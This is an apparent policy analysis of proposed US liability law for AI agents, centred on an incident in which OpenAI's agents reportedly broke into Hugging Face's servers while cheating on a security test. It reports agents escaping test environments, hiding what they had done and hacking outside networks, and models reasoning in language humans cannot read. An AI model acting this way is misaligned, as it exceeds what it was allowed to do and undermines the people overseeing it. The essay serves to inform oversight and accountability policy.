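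It is less clear that developers know how to train a safe agent. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that tests often fail to predict how AI systems will behave in the real world. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that testing gets harder as systems become more complex, especially when several agents interact.

According to Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently received some training to follow their developers' intentions and had done reasonably well on tests of it. More attention to training might therefore not have prevented the attack, which is a problem for Hawley because his prediction was specifically about the development and training of models. Liability would probably do more to improve isolation and monitoring, where developers already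 know some useful precautions, such as the monitoring system that OpenAI did not run on its July tests.

Lawsuits are also slow. Delta and CrowdStrike were still gathering evidence more than a year and a half after the outage. AI companies can release several new models in that time, so a court may be judging the precautions for an agent that nobody uses any more.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concluded that liability and regulation generally work better together, because regulators lack perfect information and companies can sometimes escape lawsuits or fail to pay. This supports adding liability rules, as Hawley wants, but not using them to replace safety regulation.

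### Evidence from other industries

There is some evidence that lawsuits change what companies do, but it is hard to say how much safer they make products. A New York Times editorial, reprinted by DT Next as *Product liability*, argues that lawsuits forced makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to make their products safer, restrict access to them, or both. It adds that Meta recently agreed to pay states billions of dollars and begin changing its policies towards children.

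The editorial lists examples but does not try to measure the effect of liability. Carmakers and aircraft makers also had to meet government safety standards and had reason to fear losing customers after a crash. Some of the improvements would have happened without lawsuits.

Shavell himself has doubts about product liability. In a 2010 Harvard Law Review article, *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, he and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that market pressure and regulation already give makers of many widely sold products strong reasons to make them safe. They thought liability might add little, and that studies of several such products supported their view. They also pointed to the high cost of running the liability system.

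Their argument is weaker for the harms in Hawley's examples. A carmaker whose brakes fail loses customers because its customers are the people who get hurt. Hugging Face was not buying the agents that attacked it, and a hospital that had never dealt with an AI company had no business to withdraw. AI developers also face fewer safety rules than carmakers. Liability may therefore do more to make AI developers careful than it does for carmakers, although nobody has measured its effect on AI developers.

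CrowdStrike is the closer comparison, and it suggests that liability may do little to make developers more careful. If the hospital's developer expected to pay for only 3% of the harm, the $150,000 safeguard would save it just $6,000 a year. That calculation leaves out damage to reputation, which probably matters a good deal to a company selling security software. A large award to Delta would raise the percentage.

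### Competition with China

Most of the Republicans at the hearing were more worried about China than about liability. Rick Scott repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive in AI, Roll Call reported. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits.

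Ernst's remark is a good objection to an American pause, which Hawley was not proposing. Under a recklessness test, a developer could keep building more capable agents as long as it took the obvious, inexpensive precautions. Ohm's strict liability would cost developers more.

Liability could still put American companies at some disadvantage. A hospital would struggle to collect damages from a developer in China, even if it could prove that the developer's agent had caused an outage. American developers would then pay for harms that some of their competitors could ignore.

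Ruben Gallego doubted that China, whose government had severely restricted the internet and social media, would suddenly let rogue agents run loose in its tightly controlled economy, according to Liu. His argument suggests that Chinese developers may face government controls, though not necessarily liability rules.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a different reply at a New York City Council hearing. He warned that America could be "racing to build" its own potential adversary, and that AI systems with the wrong goals could become a greater threat than China's AI programme (RTTNews, *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, 2026). If he is right, American developers gain little by being the first to build agents they cannot control.

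### The getaway car

Within days of Hawley's op-ed, writers on the right were discussing who should be liable. On 5 October the Washington Post printed a letter from the libertarian Cato Institute in *Who Should Be Held Liable When AI Causes Harm?* (Londono, 2026). RedState, a conservative news site, compared Hawley's proposal to making a carmaker pay because robbers used one of its cars to get away. It argued that people who commit a crime should be liable for its consequences, and cited a group of hackers in China who had impersonated Trump administration officials.

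The comparison fits the attack in Monterrey, where a person chose to break into government systems and used AI to do it, but not the Hugging Face incident, where nobody was using OpenAI's agents to commit a crime. The prototype car that leaves its test track is a closer comparison for that incident, and few people would blame only the car.

Even when a person misuses an agent, the comparison with a car is imperfect because an AI developer has more ways to prevent misuse. A carmaker can do little to make its cars useless to bank robbers without making them useless to everyone else, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse many hacking requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Arnold argued in his 2023 statement to senators that liability does little to deter people who already know they are breaking the law, and that developers have more control over whether those people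 get powerful AI. He recommended requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and build safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

RedState also warned that heavy penalties would have a "chilling effect" on AI development. That is possible, especially for small developers. But the New York Times editorial cites Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on aviation in its early days. Aviation still became a major industry, though it might have grown faster under a more lenient rule.

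### Disclosure and investigation

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing. According to Krishnan, Painter urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what the most advanced models can do, how well their safeguards work, and when agents misbehave.

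The May 2026 Frontier Risk Report from METR, which Painter leads, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for the report. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data.

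Liability makes disclosure more important but also less attractive to companies. Much of the evidence that OpenAI may have been reckless comes from OpenAI's own reports. A company facing large damages would have good reason to publish less, and its lawyers would probably tell it to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. A reporting law would help victims discover that they had a claim and stop companies from gaining an advantage by keeping quiet.

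Arnold and Llerena have since proposed a federal agency to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The agency could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had OpenAI's consent. To limit the burden on companies, they would allow investigations only after specified triggers and protect certain confidential information.

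Gaudette wanted operators of water systems and other infrastructure to have better information. He asked Congress to modernize the law on sharing cybersecurity information and to give operators a clearer federal contact during an attack. A small utility might get more immediate help from that contact than from the right to sue a developer years later.

Reporting rules may have better political prospects than most AI legislation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that a large majority in both parties could support mandatory incident reporting to Congress, perhaps enough to override a presidential veto, though he is unsure.

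### Evaluators inside the companies

Hobbhahn proposed that Congress require embedded evaluations, in which outside experts work inside a company and examine its models during development and internal use. An outside test just before release would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

He also wanted developers to preserve the written reasoning many models produce before they act, so people can inspect it. Inspection may already be getting harder. When Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form humans could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months". The previous year, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said that training other models to translate such language would be a "very brittle solution".

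OpenAI has since adopted part of the idea voluntarily. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which Hobbhahn runs, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The AI blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. For example, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine for access, and NPR reported concerns about conflicts of interest. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, which is an argument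 for Hobbhahn's proposal even though his own organization could benefit from it.

### Transparency and a slower pace

Kokotajlo also asked for transparency. He told senators there had been several groups of rogue agents, but that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, for only six days.

Kokotajlo's other proposal went well beyond anything Hawley had suggested. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate all of AI research by the end of 2028, after which people might no longer understand what their systems were doing. In one sign of movement in that direction, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026).

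Kokotajlo wants the government to slow this down by moving computing power to other uses. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested something like 10% instead. The rest could go to safety research and to serving customers, which would lower prices.

Such a cap addresses harms that liability cannot. If a developer completely loses control of its systems, a damages award will not restore control. But the cap would also restrict useful research by developers that had not been careless, and Ernst's objection about China applies to it much more directly than to Hawley's proposal.

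### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Kim argued that Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House accord, and needed to make sure they were not "just empty declarations". Blumenthal's alternative was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced in September 2025, a day before Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act.

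The bill's testing programme would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about a system before deploying it, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. The programme would assess "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, a foreign adversary's use of a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labour market.

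Hawley therefore does not expect liability alone to be enough. In mid-September 2026 he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the bill, and said that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They cited the summer's hacking by groups of agents. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

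Government testing could make up for some of the weaknesses of liability. An inspector can find a dangerous agent before it hurts anyone, whether or not its developer could afford the damages. Testers' reports could also help a court decide what a developer knew. But the Department of Energy would have to use the same unreliable tests as everyone else. And if "deploying" means releasing a system to customers, a developer could run an internal test like OpenAI's before it had to submit anything.

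### Compulsory insurance

If developers might not be able to pay, Congress could require them to carry insurance. Experts at the October panel that Keith covered discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on insurance and liability for nuclear power. The law requires nuclear operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of a very large accident, but it also caps their total liability.

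Insurance would make victims more likely to be paid, but its effect on safety is less certain. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see how much care they take. An insurer could then charge less to a developer that monitored its agents properly. If insurers cannot see how careful developers are, a careless developer pays the same premium as a careful one, and insurance gives developers less reason to spend money on safety. Compulsory insurance could also keep out small developers that could not afford the premiums, even if their work was worth the risk.

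The panel's experts said AI risks would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a 2% annual chance of a $20 million outage. If the outages are unrelated, an insurer can expect about 20 a year and budget roughly $400 million. If every hospital's agent has the same flaw, there might be no outages for decades and then 1,000 at once, costing $20 billion. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

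Nuclear insurers at least cover a limited number of power stations that government inspectors visit. An insurer covering an AI developer would need similar information about the developer's tests and safeguards. The evaluators Hobbhahn wants inside the companies could provide it if developers let them share their findings.

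## How the argument became the AI Agent Accountability Act

Going by the published summaries, Hawley and Murphy's bill would widen the federal law against hacking, and it relies on neither insurance nor inspections. Hawley had settled on the hacking law before he spoke at the hearing. On Tuesday 29 September, the day of his op-ed, he said that his legislation would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, Roll Call reported. At the hearing on Wednesday, he talked to senators about faulty products, emergency rooms and banks, an argument that would have suited a much broader bill. MeriTalk wrote afterward that it was unclear when he would introduce anything, but on Thursday 1 October he and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

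Accounts differ on whether the senators introduced the bill or only announced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they "have introduced" it. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses "announced", as Dickinson Wright still did on 9 November. Senators introduce a bill by formally submitting it, after which it receives a number and normally goes to a committee. "Announced" is the safer word because, as far as the public record showed in early December, this bill had no number, committee or published text. Outsiders know its contents from summaries, the fullest of which is MeriTalk's.

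Another bill has a similar name. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). AGENT stands for "Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer".

### The gap in the hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which takes in almost anything connected to the internet. Its text, as published by govinfo, contains three offences that deal with damage:

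- sending a program or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness.

The CFAA already punishes reckless damage, and even accidental damage, but only if someone first broke in on purpose. A hacker who enters a hospital's network to read files and accidentally crashes the emergency room's computers is guilty, but a company whose agent does the same thing probably is not if nobody at the company intended the agent to enter the network. The separate offence of obtaining information from someone else's computer also requires intentional access.

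Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, so the intent that the crime requires is missing, however reckless the company's decisions in July were. The two senators aimed to close this gap.

The Department of Justice further limits CFAA prosecutions through its charging policy, *9-48.000*, last updated in May 2022. Under the policy, prosecutors will not charge anyone with access "without authorization" unless that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. They can prove this knowledge from technical barriers, warnings, or what the defendant said and did. Some of OpenAI's agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, which would be strong evidence against a human hacker. But prosecutors cannot charge an agent, and its reasoning does not show what OpenAI's staff knew at the time.

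Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline cases of good-faith security research. OpenAI was running a security test, but the exception covers only people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and who do it in a way designed to avoid harm. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers because they were cheating, so the exception would probably not help OpenAI much. Prosecutors are also supposed to give weight to deterrence in new areas of crime, which would favor bringing charges. The department could change the policy at any time because it is only guidance, but it could not remove the word "intentionally" from the statute.

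Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. His doubt has some merit. A law that singles out AI agents might treat an agent differently from an ordinary program that does the same damage, and lawyers would argue over which programs count as agents. But a neutral version, covering anyone who recklessly releases software that can hack, might catch security researchers who publish their tools.

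Ohm's comparison of the agents with OpenAI employees does not prove the intent that hacking laws require. Ohm acknowledged to senators that this requirement, which was written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of those laws in some cases. He thought that state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could partly make up for this in civil cases.

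Other lawyers take a similar view of the criminal law. Some told Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, given that the agents acted by themselves and nothing suggests that anyone designed them to hack other networks. Courts have yet to test fully how existing laws apply to AI, according to McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*

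Newer state AI laws do not fill the gap. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but these are mostly events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. By comparison, the CFAA's lowest loss threshold is $5,000.

### Arguments that existing law is enough

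Two months before the bill, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish of the law firm Ballard Spahr argued in *AI Gone Rogue*, their advisory on the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, that the CFAA might already apply to the incidents. They said a company that deliberately switches off safeguards and leaves a test connected to outside networks could be guilty of recklessly causing damage. They cited two cases. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia found that car owners had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage the carmaker had not planned. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

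Both cases differ somewhat from OpenAI's. Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, and Morris meant his program to spread to other people's computers, though neither intended the damage. OpenAI did not intend even the access, so a prosecutor would have to argue that running hacking agents behind a weak barrier amounts to intending that they get through it. That is a very broad reading of intent, although it becomes easier to defend with each new escape.

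The advisory also cites an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order may lead to more prosecutions of criminals who use agents as tools, but it does not make an unintended break-in illegal.

The suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed against OpenAI just before the hearing may provide an earlier test. LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, the state's counterpart to the CFAA, and on its Unfair Competition Law. It argues that OpenAI cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has responded by citing its published technical report, its decision to slow development, and its decision to hold back a model that failed its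 safety standards. Those steps may show that the company behaved better afterwards, but not that the access was lawful.

But LASST has the same problem as a federal prosecutor, because state hacking laws also generally require intentional or knowing conduct. Its best reply may be that the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, which would make the break-in OpenAI's own act. That would not by itself show that OpenAI intended the break-in. A driver whose parked car rolls downhill into a neighbour's wall may well have to pay for the damage without having meant to cause it.

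According to *Media Monitor*, Hugging Face has decided not to sue OpenAI, so the company with the most obvious grievance will not test any of these theories in court.

### What the bill would change

MeriTalk describes three provisions:

- The CFAA would apply to operators that "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.
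- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit a hacking offence, attempt one or conspire to commit one.

The first of these is hard to interpret because recklessness is a state of mind, and the law does not recognize states of mind in software. Presumably the operator has to be reckless, but under 葉's summary, operators are liable only if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage. For example, a hospital might keep an appointments agent running despite obvious signs that it is trying to get into other people's systems. The hospital could be liable under MeriTalk's wording, because it knowingly ran the agent and ignored the signs, but it might escape liability under 葉's, because it never knew what the agent would do.

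The summaries also disagree about the role of state attorneys general. 葉 describes them prosecuting, while MeriTalk describes them suing for court orders. MeriTalk's version is more plausible because state attorneys general do not normally prosecute federal crimes.

The table compares what Hawley said in his op-ed and at the hearing with MeriTalk's summary of the bill.

| Point | Hawley's argument | The bill as summarized |
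|---|---|---|
| Status of agents | Agents are products | No mention of products; the bill extends the hacking statute |
| Developers | Liable for reckless design | Liable for lacking reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Operators | Liable for reckless deployment | Liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss |
| Harm | "Significant harm and damage" | Damage or loss from hacking |
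| Who may sue | Not specified | Attorneys general, for court orders; victims presumably under the CFAA's existing rules |
| Criminal penalties | For companies that know their agents are capable of crime and lack reasonable safeguards, and for users who knowingly let agents commit crimes | For developers and operators, apparently on the same terms as civil liability |

Dropping the product label helps victims in some ways. A claimant would not have to argue about whether an agent is a product or a service, or whether anyone had sold it, which is a serious difficulty with the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The CFAA also lets companies sue, because its definition of a "person" includes corporations. The AI LEAD Act would probably have left Hugging Face without a claim. The hacking statute fits the incidents of that summer better than product law does.

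The bill is a worse fit for many other agent failures. Suppose a hospital gives its own agent permission to manage patient records, and the agent mistakenly deletes the emergency room's files. Nobody has broken into anything, so the bill as summarized would not apply, however badly the developer had designed the agent. It also would not apply to an agent that recommends the wrong dose of a drug or pays a bank's money to the wrong people. Hawley's argument about product makers would cover all three cases.

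Operators may bear more of the cost than the bill suggests. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause might let the developer pass some civil costs on to a hospital, but it would not protect the developer from prosecution or from lawsuits by people who never signed the contract. The AI LEAD Act would restrict such clauses, but the summaries of the new bill do not mention them.

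### From "reckless" to "reasonable safeguards"

Hawley's op-ed proposed making developers liable for reckless design. According to MeriTalk's summary, the bill would make them liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not have reasonable safeguards. This reasonableness standard is close to the ordinary test of negligence. Since the summer of 2026, almost every developer of advanced agents has had reason to know that agents can hack, so most cases would depend only on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

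In the invented example of the $150,000 safeguard, the developer that left it out was negligent but probably not reckless, so it would have escaped liability under Hawley's op-ed but might not under his bill. The change supports his prediction that liability would make companies more careful, because the bill gives them a reason to take ordinary precautions as well as the cheapest and most obvious ones. The bill keeps the recklessness standard for operators, so they would be better protected than developers.

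Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner who fails to lock its cage is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it. This comparison suits the bill better than Hawley's toy car, because the bill makes a developer's liability depend on whether it took precautions. The bill is more lenient than strict liability, which usually applies to tiger owners and holds them responsible even if they locked the cage.

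This standard is severe for criminal cases, though. In MeriTalk's paraphrase, the op-ed proposed letting prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents were capable of crimes. The bill adds companies that only had reason to know. Participants in the panel Keith covered pointed out that some criminal statutes accept recklessness or another standard short of intent, but few people would expect a serious federal crime to consist of underestimating a risk and buying too weak a safeguard. The bill's text may well have a stricter test for criminal cases that the summary leaves out. If it does not, other senators would probably want to narrow this provision most.

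### Prison for executives

When promoting the bill, Hawley spoke of companies being "on the hook for any damage", while Murphy said that it "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time".

It is unclear from the summaries how an executive could go to prison, because the liable party is the developer, which is normally a company. To imprison its chief executive, prosecutors would have to charge that person and usually prove that he or she took some part in the offence. In a company the size of OpenAI, the person who approves a test's safeguards may be several levels below the top. OpenAI's defence that its leaders did not understand the agents' message board would be much weaker if "reason to know" applied to individuals as well as to the company.

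The maximum sentence is just as unclear. Under the present CFAA, someone who breaks into a computer on purpose and recklessly causes damage faces up to five years for a first offence if the damage leads to one of several listed harms, and up to one year if it does not. Intentional damage can bring up to ten years, or life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. Because the life sentence requires intentional damage, a developer whose careless safeguards led to a patient's death would not face it unless the bill changes this.

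### The hospital and the bank under the statute

The listed harms are:

1. losses of at least $5,000 in a year to one or more people;
2. actual or potential interference with someone's medical examination, diagnosis, treatment or care;
3. physical injury;
4. a threat to public health or safety;
5. damage to a computer the US government uses for justice, defence or national security;
6. damage to ten or more protected computers in a year.

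Any of the first five also opens the way to a civil suit.

Hawley's crashed emergency room is the example the bill handles best, if the bill does what its sponsors describe. It falls within the second category even if every patient recovers, because potential interference with treatment is enough. A prosecutor would not need the medical evidence that makes a stroke patient's claim so difficult.

The patient might not be able to get compensation under the CFAA. Only someone who suffers "damage or loss" can sue, and the statute defines both words in terms of computers. Damage means impairment of data, programs, systems or information. Loss means reasonable costs, such as those of investigating the attack and restoring the system, along with lost revenue and other consequences of an interruption of service. The hospital would have both. A patient left disabled by a delayed scan could argue that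 extra medical bills are a cost of the interruption, but would still have to prove that the delay caused the disability. For most patients, it would still be more natural to sue under state injury law.

The bank has a strong claim. Its lost revenue and repair bills would pass $5,000 within hours, and the definition of damage settles the argument over whether data count as property, which the bank might lose under ordinary injury law.

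Its customers might have a claim. "Loss" covers costs to "any victim", which might include a $75 late fee charged to a customer who could not pay rent. The $5,000 threshold applies to all victims' losses combined, so 67 customers with the same fee would meet it with a total of $5,025. A developer would reply that the victims are the people whose computers the agent attacked, and a court worried about claims from 2 million account holders might agree. When the $5,000 loss is the only listed harm, the CFAA limits damages to economic ones, but this would not affect a customer seeking only the late fee.

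Hugging Face would have little trouble with these categories, since investigating the intrusion must have cost well over $5,000. Its difficulty under the present law is proving intent. Even if the bill passed, it would probably come too late for Hugging Face, because Congress cannot make past conduct criminal and courts generally assume that a new civil liability applies only to future conduct unless the statute says otherwise.

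### The ban on suits over software design

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA, the statute Hawley chose to amend, allows civil suits, but its last sentence bars any action under that subsection for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". This contradicts his comparison with manufacturers, because it protects from such suits a product maker who designs something carelessly, the kind of defendant he had in mind.

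Neither MeriTalk nor 葉 reports that the bill would change this sentence. If it stays, a developer sued for unreasonable safeguards would argue that the claim is about negligent software design and ask the court to dismiss it. The claimant could answer that the new provision is more recent and more specific, and that Congress is unlikely to have created civil liability for developers and then cancelled it a few lines later. The claimant could also avoid the issue by suing over how the company ran the agent. Leaving a test network connected to the internet, or not switching on a monitoring system, is arguably careless operation rather than careless design.

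That second answer would have helped Hugging Face if it had wanted to sue, because OpenAI ran the agents itself. It would not help a hospital attacked by an agent that another business had bought and was running. In that case the developer would have contributed only the design, and the ban might defeat the hospital's claim.

The ban covers only private suits under section 1030(g). It does not affect prosecutions, and it should not affect suits by attorneys general if the bill separately authorizes them. If the sentence stays in, the bill could still threaten developers with prison and court orders while giving their victims much less chance of compensation. That would be at odds with Hawley's argument, which began with "you pay for it". Hawley and Murphy could prevent this by adding an exception for the liability their bill creates. Ohm's suggestion of letting consumers sue under the CFAA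 would need a similar exception for complaints about an agent's design.

### The new Congress and the House draft

The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan. A month later, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, so the two senators will have to introduce theirs then, even if they already did so in 2026. Murphy will be in the majority, and Hawley, a Republican, will lose the chairmanship he used to hold the hearing.

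The new majorities should help a bill that punishes AI companies, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. But Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so supporters would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even with every Democrat in favour. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several kinds of AI bill but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

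On 7 October a House Democrat proposed a rival approach, draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). On the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks. In its stated aim, the House draft is closer to what Hawley told the hearing than his own bill is, because it bases liability on harm rather than on a break-in. Congress could pass both, using the Hawley-Murphy bill against agents that hack and a broader law for cases like the hospital whose own agent deletes its records.
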